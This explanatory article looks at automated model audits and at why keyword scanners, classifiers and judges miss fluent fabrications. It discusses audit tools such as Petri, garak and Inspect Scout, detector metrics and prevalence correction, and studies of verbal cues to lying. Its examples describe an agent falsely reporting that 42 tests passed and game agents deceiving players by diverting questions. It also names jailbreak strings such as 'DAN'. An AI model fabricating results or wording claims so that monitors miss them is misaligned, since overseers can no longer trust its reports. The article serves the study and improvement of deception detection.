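# Surface-pattern detectors and fluent deception in automated model audits

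## Automated audits and the detectors they use

An automated model audit is a test of an AI model in which software does most of the questioning and grading. Auditors run these tests to learn how a model behaves across many situations, including whether it makes false or deceptive statements. The software that picks out such statements is called a detector. Many detectors respond to surface markers, such as a hedge like "I believe", a stock phrase, or an odd-looking link, which a program can spot without knowing whether the statement is true. A detector that relies mainly on these markers is a surface-pattern detector. It is weak at catching fluent fabrications, which are claims a model made up and stated in plain, confident language with none of the markers.

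Petri is a typical tool for automated audits. The AI company Anthropic released it as open source in October 2025 and later handed it to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. It uses three language models: an auditor, a target and a judge. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor receives a short written scenario, invents a user and a setting, and holds a conversation with the target, which is the model under test. The judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted flattery of the user, and cites messages to justify each score. The full set has more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each and takes a few hours to run. Without such a tool, according to Anthropic, researchers build the test environments, run the model, read the transcripts and add up the results themselves. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude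 Sonnet 4.5.

Such tests produce more text than researchers can read. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents based on nine models through 71 hacking exercises, which produced 6,390 samples. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* compares the length of many of the transcripts to that of a novel. Researchers therefore read some of the transcripts and use detectors to check the rest.

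A transcript is the stored text of a model's exchange. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its transcript usually contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also counts the model's written reasoning, where the developer makes it available, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes as part of a transcript. An execution trace is a narrower record, in which the surrounding software logs which tools ran and what they returned. The format in Meridian Labs' *Transcripts* keeps message history and event history in separate fields, with tool calls among the events. The distinction matters because the model writes its own account of its work but does not write the execution trace.

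In Petri, the auditor model simulates the tools, so the recorded tool outputs are also invented. Comparing the target's claims with that record can show that the target misreported what it received, but it can't show anything about the world outside the test.

### Honest error, fabrication and lie

A false statement in a transcript may be an honest error, such as an outdated population figure that the model believes is correct. A fabrication is something the model made up and presents as fact, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper, whether or not the model meant to deceive. A lie is a false statement that the model believes is false. The categories overlap, since an invented test result is also a lie if the model believes that no test ran.

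The wording of a statement does not establish whether it is an error, a fabrication or a lie. Errors and lies have to be false, which depends on the facts. Fabrication depends on where the statement came from. Lying also depends on what the model believed, so an honest error and a lie can have identical wording.

Fabrication comes closest to being provable from text, provided the text includes more than the statement itself. If an agent reports a result and the transcript contains every tool output it received, a reader can see that none of them supports the result. Lies are harder to prove because a model can deceive without writing down its intention, though an admission in its written reasoning is strong evidence.

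### What each kind of detector reads

In an invented transcript, a user asks an agent to run a project's tests and report back. The agent calls its test tool, which returns "command not found". The agent's written reasoning then discusses how to lay out the summary and never mentions the error. Its final message reads "All 42 tests pass, and the release is ready to ship." No test ran, so the 42 passes are a fabrication. Whether they are also a lie depends on whether the agent noticed the error.

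| Detector | Input | Output | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword scanner | Text of chosen messages or tool records | Matches and their locations | Almost nothing |
| Text classifier | Text, up to a length limit | A probability for each class | Low; a small model on an ordinary processor will do |
| Activation probe | The model's internal states while it processes the text | A score for each word fragment or statement | Very low per item, but only with access to the model's internals |
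| Judge | The transcript and written instructions | A verdict or score, usually with an explanation | High; at least one call to a large model per transcript |
| Trace-grounded check | A claim and the execution trace | Agreement, conflict or no record | Low for a simple lookup, higher if a model must first extract the claims |

A keyword scanner flags text that contains listed words or matches a set pattern. With a list of hedges such as "probably" and "should", it finds nothing in the agent's final message. An auditor could instead search the tool outputs for "command not found" and get a match, but the same search would also flag an agent that honestly reported the failure. Some rules target fabrication more directly. *Hallucination detectors (9)*, the reference page of a small open-source tool, lists a rule for phantom citations that covers fake document identifiers and web domains ending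 in ".invalid". A rule about domain endings would miss a made-up reference with an ordinary-looking address.

A text classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into classes such as honest and deceptive. It can detect combinations of words that no one would think to list. But if it is given only the agent's last sentence, better training won't help it distinguish that agent from one whose 42 tests really did pass, because the second agent could write the identical sentence and would get the same score.

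The activation probe uses the model's internal numbers as input instead of its words. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, *h*, for every word fragment. The builder of a probe records these lists on honest and deceptive examples and fits a weight to each number. In the simplest design, the score is *w·h + b*, where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A high score on the agent's last sentence would mean that its internal state resembled its states on the deceptive examples. No other detector in the table has any access to something like belief, but what the probe tracks depends on the examples used to build it.

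A judge is a language model instructed to read a transcript and give a verdict on it. It can compare the final message with earlier tool output and detect conflicts between them, and when it does, it is more than a surface-pattern detector. But a judge that is given only the final message, or that gives most weight to the message's confident tone, has no advantage over the classifier. Judges also make errors of their own.

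A trace-grounded check compares a model's account of its actions with the execution trace. If the account includes a claim that 42 tests passed, but the trace shows only one failed call to the test tool and no results, the check would find the mismatch. The tone of the message does not affect the result. The check covers only claims about actions recorded in the trace, so it would not catch a wrong date for a battle.

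Auditors can combine these methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. The system starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. This order fits the table, with the method that needs the fewest resources first.

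### garak, from keyword lists to judges

Keyword detectors have a well-documented history in garak, a free tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (*garak*, 2024) modelled it on the scanners that security staff use to map computer networks. Its probes, which are unrelated to activation probes, send a model prompts that should make it fail, and its detectors check the responses. According to garak's *Understanding detectors*, the probes often produce tens of thousands of responses, far too many for a person to grade.

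One early family of probes prompted a model to play "DAN", short for "do anything now", a character without rules. The matching detector searched the response for strings such as "DAN", "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken". Derczynski and colleagues compared these detectors to the signatures in security software, which recognise a known threat by a fixed pattern. They conceded that each detector, like each signature, catches a single known issue and does not generalise to new ones. Because of this weakness, they added trained classifiers, including some for toxic language and misleading claims.

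One 2024 detector labeled "keyword-based" looks up package names in live repositories such as PyPI, the public registry for Python. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it. The lookup catches an invented name even if it looks ordinary, because the result depends on whether the name is in the registry. The label "keyword-based" hides the fact that this detector checks the model's output against an outside source.

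The current version of garak compares package names with stored snapshots of package registries for seven programming languages. The default Python list dates from 31 October 2024. If the list is older than the model's knowledge, the detector may flag a real package that was published after the snapshot. If the list is newer, the detector can miss a name the model made up, because someone has since published a package under that name.

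Garak 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, and the tool has added newer kinds of detector without dropping the old ones. For detecting refusals, it still has a list of phrases from ChatGPT's messages, along with a classifier trained on about 19,900 synthetic samples. It now also has a judge model, which by default is Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta.

Of garak's detectors, those for false claims are the most relevant to deception. They include a keyword list, a small classifier and a model trained to recognise contradiction. All three check whether the answer refutes a claim, without checking whether the claim is true. This works because the relevant probe gives the model statements already known to be false, so a good answer rejects them. In an ordinary transcript, nobody has marked the false statements beforehand.

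The small classifier also shows how narrow the training of such a tool can be, since its examples of refutation all came from one model on one day. According to Hugging Face's *refutation_detector_distilbert*, its developers put "Explain why" in front of true and false claims, sent them to GPT-3.5 on 1 June 2023 and kept the first sentence of each answer. They then removed about 10% of the data by hand and used the remaining answers to false claims as the examples of refutation.

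The choice of detector can change the result a great deal. AVID (2026), an open archive of AI vulnerability reports, published a garak run on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Of 150 answers to false claims, the classifier passed 113, the contradiction model 69 and the keyword list 67. A fourth detector, which looks for safety messages, passed one. The detectors look for different signals, so these totals don't show how accurate each one is. But the classifier must have passed at least 46 answers in which the keyword list found no refutation. AVID (2026) also published a run on Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, in which the classifier passed 123 answers and the keyword list 122. A keyword list may agree with a classifier on one model's phrasing and disagree on another's, and even near-identical totals can hide disagreement about individual answers.

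### Two scanners in one tool

AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, a tool for searching stored transcripts. It has a text-pattern scanner and a language-model scanner, and auditors can run either one during a test or afterwards.

The first, in Meridian Labs' *Grep Scanner*, is a keyword scanner in the sense used here. The user supplies words or a pattern, such as the general form of a web address, and the scanner returns the number of matches, a snippet of text around each and a reference to the message. The same search on the same transcript always gives the same result. The scanner can also search tool events, including each tool's name, arguments and output, so it reaches into the execution trace. Even there, it only counts matches and does not compare the tool's output with what the agent later claimed.

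The language-model scanner uses a language model as a judge to answer a question the user writes, such as whether the assistant refused a request. The software numbers the messages and pastes them into a prompt with the question and instructions to give an explanation that cites message numbers, then a verdict in a fixed format. Under the default settings in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the judge receives the model's reasoning and tool calls but not the system messages, which carry the developer's standing instructions. An auditor can also hide the reasoning and the tool calls. In the invented example above, hiding the tool calls would remove the only evidence against the agent.

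AISI's *Scanners* recommends pattern search for plain text patterns and a language model for more nuanced judgements. Dubois and colleagues reached a similar view when a keyword search missed some refusals that used other words.

### Measuring a detector

Auditors test a detector by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust. In Inspect Scout, according to Meridian Labs' *Validation*, a person reviews some transcripts and records the result the scanner should have returned for each.

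Suppose that 1,000 transcripts include 50 with a fabrication. A detector flags 40 of those 50, and also 95 of the 950 honest ones.

- Recall is the share of real fabrications that the detector flags: 40 of 50, or 0.80.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are real fabrications: 40 of 135, or about 0.30.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest items that it flags: 95 of 950, or 0.10.
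- Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates on deceptive and honest items: the average of 0.80 and 0.90, or 0.85. Chance is 0.5.
- AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random deceptive item above a random honest one: if it does so in 90 of 100 such pairs, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5.

Medical researchers use the term "sensitivity" for recall. IEEE's *Sensitivity and specificity* pairs it with specificity, the share of negative cases that a test correctly clears. The detector in the example has a specificity of 0.90. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when fabrications are rare. The detector is right 89.5% of the time. A program that never flags anything would be right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

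AUROC requires a graded score, such as a probability. It does not depend on the threshold the auditor sets for a flag, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold actually used. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* instead ranks detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. The example detector would have an F1 of 0.43, which is moderate on garak's scale.

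Recall matters most for fluent fabrication and is the hardest measure to obtain. An auditor who reads only the flagged transcripts can calculate precision but can't tell how many fabrications the detector missed. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise also reviewing a sample of the unflagged transcripts. In the example, the 865 unflagged transcripts include 10 missed fabrications, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one.

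## What the wording of a claim can reveal, in theory

The sentence "I ran the tests and all passed" is the same whether the tests passed or never ran. A detector whose only input is that sentence must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, so it can't flag the fabrication without also flagging the honest report. Adding randomness wouldn't help, because the detector would flag both with the same probability.

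Surface markers therefore correlate with falsehood but are not part of it. Hedges may be more common in fabrications than in honest reports, and a detector can use that difference while it lasts, but a statement can be false without containing a hedge.

*SIFT* (2026) proves a general form of this argument for detectors that intervene on a model and record how it responds. Let *R* be everything the detector observes about a case, and let *g* be the rule that turns *R* into a score. If two cases have the same *R*, they get the same score *g(R)*, so no threshold can separate them. No choice of *g* can change this, so separating the cases requires information beyond *R*, such as the model's internal states or, for a claim about tests, the execution trace.

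Fact-checking researchers found this problem in FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, against 33.3% for always guessing one label. Much of its success came from phrases such as "did not" and "failed to", which writers had used to turn true claims into false ones. In the training data, 88% of the uses of "failed to" were in refuted claims.

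The team then built a test set in which every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. A detector that reads only the claim can do no better than guess. The accuracy of a leading system that did read the evidence dropped from 81.8% to 58.7%, which suggests that it had also relied on the wording. One of the paper's examples, "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won the title in 2019, when the same wording became false.

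Checking a claim against the facts may not show whether it is deceptive. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) defines deception by what the speaker believes, so a true statement can be deceptive. An agent that believes the tests failed but reports that they passed is trying to deceive, even if they did pass.

### What weakens the argument

The argument is strictly valid only when the detector's whole input is the same in the true and the false case. A long transcript is less likely to meet that condition than a single sentence, because a false account has to agree with the rest of the transcript. If an agent reports 42 passing tests in one message and 40 in another, with no new run in between, at least one of the figures is wrong. *LH-Deception* (2025) gives its judge the entire conversation so that contradictions between rounds are visible. But a surface-pattern detector can't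 use such contradictions, and a fabrication that is consistent throughout doesn't contain any.

Longer text can also help in a purely statistical way. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, studied how well any detector could separate AI-written text from human text. The answer depends on the total variation distance, *TV*, between the two kinds of text. It is 0 if both produce every possible text with the same probability and 1 if they have no texts in common. The same mathematics applies to fabricated and honest statements:

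- recall ≤ false positive rate + *TV*
- AUROC ≤ ½ + *TV* − *TV*²/2

If the total variation distance (*TV*) between honest and fabricated text is 0.1, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of only about 0.6. But if the detector can pool many samples from the same source, the distance between the pools grows towards 1. The number of samples it needs grows with 1/*TV*², so a small difference in style takes a lot of text to detect, but any difference is detectable with enough samples. Pooling could expose a model that habitually fabricates in a slightly unusual style. It helps less with one false sentence in an otherwise honest transcript, because the honest sentences are not samples of fabrication.

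Another hopeful result comes from *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), which treats a language as a set of valid statements. A detector succeeds if its verdicts are right from some point on. If it learns only from correct statements, it can succeed only for restricted families of languages. If it also learns from false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable family. But the theorem assumes that each statement is permanently valid or invalid, and a claim like "All tests passed" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday.

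Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that language models mostly don't word false statements differently from true ones, because a model writes in the same style whatever the purpose. They tested this with Grover, a model that both writes news text and detects machine-written news. After training on labelled examples, the detector separated Grover's true answers to questions about news articles from its false ones with 71% accuracy. Some of that may come from length, since a longer answer has more chances to include an error, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy was 62%. When the researchers removed one negation from a newspaper article and added another elsewhere, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. The same kind of detector was much better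 at recognising machine-written text, and could tell with 95% accuracy whether a machine had extended a human-written article.

*RogueAI* (2026) found clearer differences in an Italian-language game in which human players question truthful and deceptive AI agents. Across 2,269 answers, the deceptive agent wrote shorter replies, hedged more and asked the player three times as many questions per turn (0.36 against 0.12). These markers could help a detector in that game. But the agent was playing a deceiver, which may explain its evasive manner, and a coding agent that makes up a test result has no such role.

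Another weakness of deliberately prompted examples is that they may not be false. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate misleading stories and kept those that a judge model rated as credible and worth sharing. Two people checked 150 of these stories and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. A detector trained to separate such stories from ordinary text could learn how models write when asked for misinformation without learning anything about falsehood.

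### Counting fabrications with a keyword scanner

Even an imperfect correlate can help an auditor estimate how common fabrications are. Suppose 400 of 10,000 transcripts contain a fabrication, and 100 of those 400 also carry a surface marker. A keyword scanner flags 90% of the marked fabrications and 2% of all other transcripts.

The detector flags 90 marked fabrications, 6 of the 300 unmarked ones and 192 of the 9,600 honest transcripts. Of these 288 flags, 96 are correct, so its precision is 33%. It catches 96 of the 400 fabrications, so its recall is 24%. The apparent rate of fabrication is the share of transcripts it flags, 2.88%, while the true rate is 4%.

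Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard solution is a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the apparent rate as the sum of correct and false flags:

apparent rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

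Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the scanner's figures, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.24 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.22 = 0.04, the correct 4%. The auditor can therefore recover the number of fabrications even though the scanner misses about three-quarters of them.

The correction can also lower an estimate. Edwards and colleagues applied it to a survey in East Africa in which 5.3% of pregnant participants had a positive rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the study that measured the test's specificity included only 32 people without HIV.

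The scanner example is fragile in the same way. If the auditor assumes a specificity of 97.5% instead of 98%, the corrected rate falls from 4% to 1.8%, and at 98.5% it rises to 6.1%. The rate changes this much because the correction divides by 0.22, which multiplies any error in the numerator by more than four. This denominator, called Youden's *J*, equals recall minus the false positive rate, so by Chakraborty and colleagues' first inequality it cannot exceed *TV*. For any detector that uses only wording, the correction therefore becomes less reliable as fabrications more closely resemble honest statements.

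### When the style changes and the fabrications do not

Now suppose a new version of the model writes more plainly. It still fabricates in 400 of 10,000 transcripts, but only 20 of them carry a marker. The scanner flags 18 of those, about 8 of the 380 unmarked fabrications and the same 192 honest transcripts, or about 218 in total. The apparent rate is 2.18%. If the auditor corrects this using the old recall of 24%, the estimate is 0.8%. Fabrication appears to have fallen by about four-fifths, but the true rate is still 4%.

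The flag count can't reveal the mistake, because a model that had really improved would produce the same count. The last column of the table shows such a model, with 80 fabrications and the original share of markers.

| | Original model | Plainer style | Fewer fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 400 | 400 | 80 |
| Fabrications with a marker | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Total flags | 288 | 218 | 218 |
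| Correct flags | 96 | 26 | 19 |
| Recall | 24% | 6.4% | 24% |
| Corrected rate, using a recall of 24% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Missed fabrications | 304 | 374 | 61 |
| Expected fabrications in 500 unflagged transcripts | 16 | 19 | 3 |

A falling flag count can therefore mean fewer fabrications or fewer markers. Reading every flagged transcript would hardly help, since the auditor would find about 26 fabrications in one case and 19 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. With the new recall of 6.4%, the formula would again give 4%, but the auditor cannot know the new recall without looking for the fabrications the scanner missed.

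*From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of disease surveillance, notes that the estimator is unbiased in large samples if the test's characteristics stay constant. That assumption is often reasonable for a blood test, but it is much stronger for a keyword scanner, whose recall depends on how the model writes.

The same issue affects judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to their verdicts and estimates their error rates from a calibration set, which consists of examples with trusted labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that auditors can safely reuse one calibration set for every model only if the judge's error rates are the same for each model. Any mismatch produces a bias that grows as *J* shrinks.

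In one of Fiedler's tests, a judge graded answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate excluded zero, so an auditor who looked only at the interval would have had no warning that the estimate was wrong. The judge's *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but its interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

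In the extreme case, a detector flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined the automated quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check failed none of 100 conversations, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules and ignored problems that a judge model had noted, so wording did not cause the misses. But whenever a detector flags nothing, for whatever reason, the apparent rate is zero and the formula gives zero or a negative number, however many defects there are.

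### Sampling the unflagged transcripts

Auditors can distinguish a change in style from a real improvement by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag. In the example, a sample of 500 would contain about 19 fabrications if only the style had changed and about 3 if the model had improved. Random variation in the sample is very unlikely to make one case look like the other.

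The sample also provides a new estimate of recall to replace the outdated one. If 19 of 500 sampled unflagged transcripts contain a fabrication, then about 372 of all 9,782 unflagged transcripts do. Adding the 26 that the auditor confirmed among the flags gives 398, or 4.0% of all transcripts, so the scanner's estimated recall is 26 of 398, or 6.5%. The true fabrication rate is still quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 5.6%, but the whole interval is well above the misleading 0.8%.

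Auditors have to read more transcripts when fabrications are rarer. For rare behaviours, Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner and then reviewing what it finds. This saves work, but if the broader scanner also depends on wording, it will miss many of the same fluent fabrications. Some of the sample should therefore come from transcripts that no scanner has selected. Dubois and colleagues also recommend hiding the scanner's verdicts from the reviewers.

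Reviewers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations independently. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked, so a single reader's count is more likely to be too low than too high.

Counting lies this way is harder than counting fabrications. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence, because each label requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. Without such labels, an auditor can't measure a detector's recall for strategic deception, and so can't apply the correction formula.

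## Studies of verbal cues to lying

Psychologists have studied for decades whether any surface markers usually accompany lies, almost always using lies told by people. They call these markers verbal cues, and most of the cues that automated detectors look for come from their theories.

### Why a lie might read differently

According to each theory, lying changes how a person produces language. The table draws on the accounts in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* and in Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*.

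| Theory | Why lies should differ | Predicted markers |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | A liar has to suppress the truth, invent a substitute and keep it consistent | Shorter, simpler text; fewer contrast words such as "but" and "except" |
| Self-preservation | A liar wants distance from the lie and from any blame | Fewer uses of "I" and "my"; more hedges |
| Reality monitoring | An invented event leaves no memory of sights, sounds or places | Fewer sensory details, times and locations |
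| Verifiability approach | A liar avoids details that someone could check | Fewer names, places and dates; more general claims |
| Information manipulation | A liar misleads by leaving things out or blurring them | Vague or irrelevant statements |

Some of the predicted verbal signs of lying are opposites. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* lists both hedges such as "maybe" and emphatic words such as "definitely" and "absolutely" among the expected signs. Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, also treat overconfidence as a sign of lying. They studied 150 sessions of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only the real one had to answer truthfully. After questioning all three, the show's judges picked the right one 41.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. If liars hedge in one setting and overstate in another, a keyword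 scanner can't use either marker unless it accounts for the setting.

The theories behind these verbal cues also describe human minds. A coding agent that makes up a test result may feel no strain or fear of blame, though it might still have learned the habits of human liars from its training text.

### What studies of human liars found

*Cues to deception* (2003), a psychology review, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues, some of them nonverbal. Liars were less forthcoming than truth-tellers and told less compelling stories, and the cues were stronger when the liars badly wanted to succeed. But many cues were only weakly linked to lying, or not linked at all. Liars' stories also contained fewer ordinary imperfections, so a smooth account doesn't prove honesty even in people.

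Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, in *Are computers effective lie detectors?*, combined 44 studies covering 79 cues, all of which software can count. They confirmed several of the predictions, including that lies contain more negative emotion and fewer sensory words. However, *The Mafiascum Dataset* (2018), summarising their results, notes that effect sizes varied widely with the type of lie, the medium and the liar's motivation. One cue was associated with lying in some contexts and with telling the truth in others.

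The typical effect is small. For single cues counted with word lists, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, cite an earlier estimate of *g* = 0.26, which means that liars and truth-tellers differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They convert this to accuracy with a formula that assumes equal numbers of lies and honest statements:

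accuracy = Φ(*g*/2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve below a given point. The result is an accuracy of 55.2%, which implies a total variation distance of only about 0.10 on this cue, and so an AUROC of at most about 0.6. Counting checkable details does slightly better, at 59.7%.

### Testing the cues across corpora

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined whether the same cues indicate deception in different collections of texts. It defines deception as a mismatch between what people claim and what they believe. For the first German corpus, the researchers therefore asked people to argue for an assigned claim, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and then to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the claim.

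Arguing for a claim can change the writer's mind, so the researchers reversed the order for a second German corpus and an English one, asking for participants' beliefs before their arguments. Each participant chose which of ten statements they believed most strongly, explained why, and then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite view. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum. The three corpora together contain 2,803 texts.

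No cue had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three. The researchers then ran the same tests on four older English datasets, in which people had lied about their opinions, their plans for the coming week or any topic they liked. Some cues had significant correlations there, but these were weak, between about −0.2 and 0.3, and the significant cues differed between datasets. A varied vocabulary, supposedly a sign of honesty, was more common in the lies in three of the four. A standard software score for "authentic" writing was higher for honest texts in the two opinion datasets and higher for lies in the other two.

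Trained classifiers similarly reached F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8 on one of the opinion datasets but performed close to chance on the new corpora. The researchers concluded that earlier successes came largely from quirks in how each dataset was built.

Despite their null result, the researchers could have missed real cues to lying. The participants had little to lose, and the statistical correction for testing many cues at once can hide a weak effect. The researchers also suspect that persuasive writing removes differences that would be visible in other kinds of lie. If so, auditors would have more trouble detecting lies in an agent's closing summary, which may resemble a persuasive argument more than a nervous answer under questioning.

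### The accuracy ceiling

Detectors that combine many cues do better than any single cue. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on automatically detecting human lies in text, covering 289 reports and 6,136 models. They pooled the results of 3,653 of these models, tested on 97 datasets, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% for data in which half the statements are lies. Methods in which people code each text by hand reach 70% or 71%. Because such different approaches have similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues propose that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%.

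They attribute the ceiling mainly to the data. Only 12% of the reports used statements that someone could fully verify. Most commonly, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply. Better software made little difference by comparison. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, added only 1.5 percentage points over word counts and similar features. Large language models, mostly used through prompting, did 1.2 points worse than traditional statistical models.

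About a quarter of the reports used the field's most popular dataset, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A classifier could score well on it by learning to distinguish the two groups of writers.

The word "ceiling" is a little misleading, because 74.4% is an average and some models score well above it. The average is probably also too high, since only 24% of the models were tested on a dataset other than the one used for training. Testing on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on average, and in some studies accuracy fell to chance. The estimates of what limits accuracy are less certain. The same statistical analysis predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, far worse than guessing, for one group of poorly labelled data. Loconte and colleagues warn that they could not separate the effect of those labels from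 the effect of the data's source.

One of their findings is directly relevant to audits in which fabrications are rare. When 90% of the items belonged to one class, the average predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% that would have come from always naming the larger class.

Loconte and colleagues expect better labels and a large multilingual corpus to raise the ceiling, whereas *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* questions whether text alone contains enough signal. Borgese and colleagues have put 41 datasets, with 387,995 statements, into a common format, which could help settle the question. However, 29 of the datasets are in English, and in 22 the individual statements can't be verified. Loconte and colleagues left out studies of lies told by language models, so their ceiling can't be assumed to apply to audits.

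### RogueAI, where markers beat people

The best evidence that surface markers can expose a deceptive model comes from the Italian game described in *RogueAI*. Visitors to a science festival completed 415 sessions over three days. In each, the player read about a fictional crime, such as an insulting email sent from the festival's account, and questioned two AI agents about it. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and one had secret permission to lie. After asking each agent up to four questions, the player decided which one to shut off.

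The researchers later counted the words, question marks, ellipses and hedges in the agents' answers, using a list of 19 Italian hedging expressions such as *forse* ("perhaps"). They entered each agent's averages and the differences between the two agents into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. They trained it on four-fifths of the sessions and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits until every session had been used for testing.

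| Method | Correct choice of the deceptive agent |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the four markers | 75.6% |
| Choosing the agent with fewer words | 60.8% |
| Human players | 56.6% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Question marks had the most weight in the regression, followed by hedges. Word count had the least.

The players concentrated on what the agents said. In about two-thirds of the sessions they asked both agents nearly the same questions, which did not noticeably improve their results. Asking about details of the case didn't help either, perhaps because both agents knew the same facts. Players who accused an agent outright were correct less often than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%). The game favored wording over content as a cue to lying, because the crimes were fictional and players had no execution trace to consult.

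### From the game to an audit

The strongest marker, answering with a question, may have come from the agent's instructions. In all three of the game's scenarios, the deceptive agent had instructions to "divert" if the player asked about its part in the crime, and a question is an easy way to divert. A detector built on prompted deception may therefore not recognise spontaneous deception. Some of the answers labelled deceptive may also have been entirely accurate, because the deceptive agent was free to tell the truth whenever that suited it.

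The regression also had an easier task than an auditor does, because it only had to pick the deceptive agent from a pair that contained exactly one. Accuracy on this task is close to what AUROC measures. If the scores of honest and deceptive agents follow bell curves of equal width, 75.6% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 69% on agents judged one at a time. Even 69% may be too high an estimate for an auditor, because the two agents in a session answered the same player about the same crime, and comparing them cancels out much of the variation that an auditor would face.

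An audit usually has one transcript and no honest version to compare it with. The deception researcher Timothy Levine points out that no cue is honest or deceptive in itself, because a cue is only a difference from honest communication. In RogueAI, 29.8% of the deceptive agent's answers contained a hedge, compared with 16.6% of the truthful agent's. Suppose the same rates applied to 10,000 answers, of which 400 were deceptive, and an auditor flagged every answer that contained a hedge. The auditor would flag about 119 deceptive answers and 1,594 honest ones, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct.

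An auditor could create a baseline by collecting known honest answers from the same model. But those answers would also have to come from the same kind of task, since a model may hedge more about medical advice than about arithmetic whether or not it is lying.

Finally, the sessions used to test the regression came from the same three scenarios as those used to train it, with the same model and instructions. In the studies of human lies, this kind of test gave higher scores than a test on a new dataset.

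### Other games, other markers

Two studies of models playing other games suggest that the markers from RogueAI may not transfer. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and try to avoid being voted out by the rest. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 150 games played in Chinese by 12 models. Like the deceptive agent in RogueAI, ordinary wolves used more words expressing uncertainty than ordinary villagers did, but they also used more words expressing certainty, by almost the same margin. When the researchers gave six models a wolf's identity and told them to speak like villagers, the models' language became more certain.

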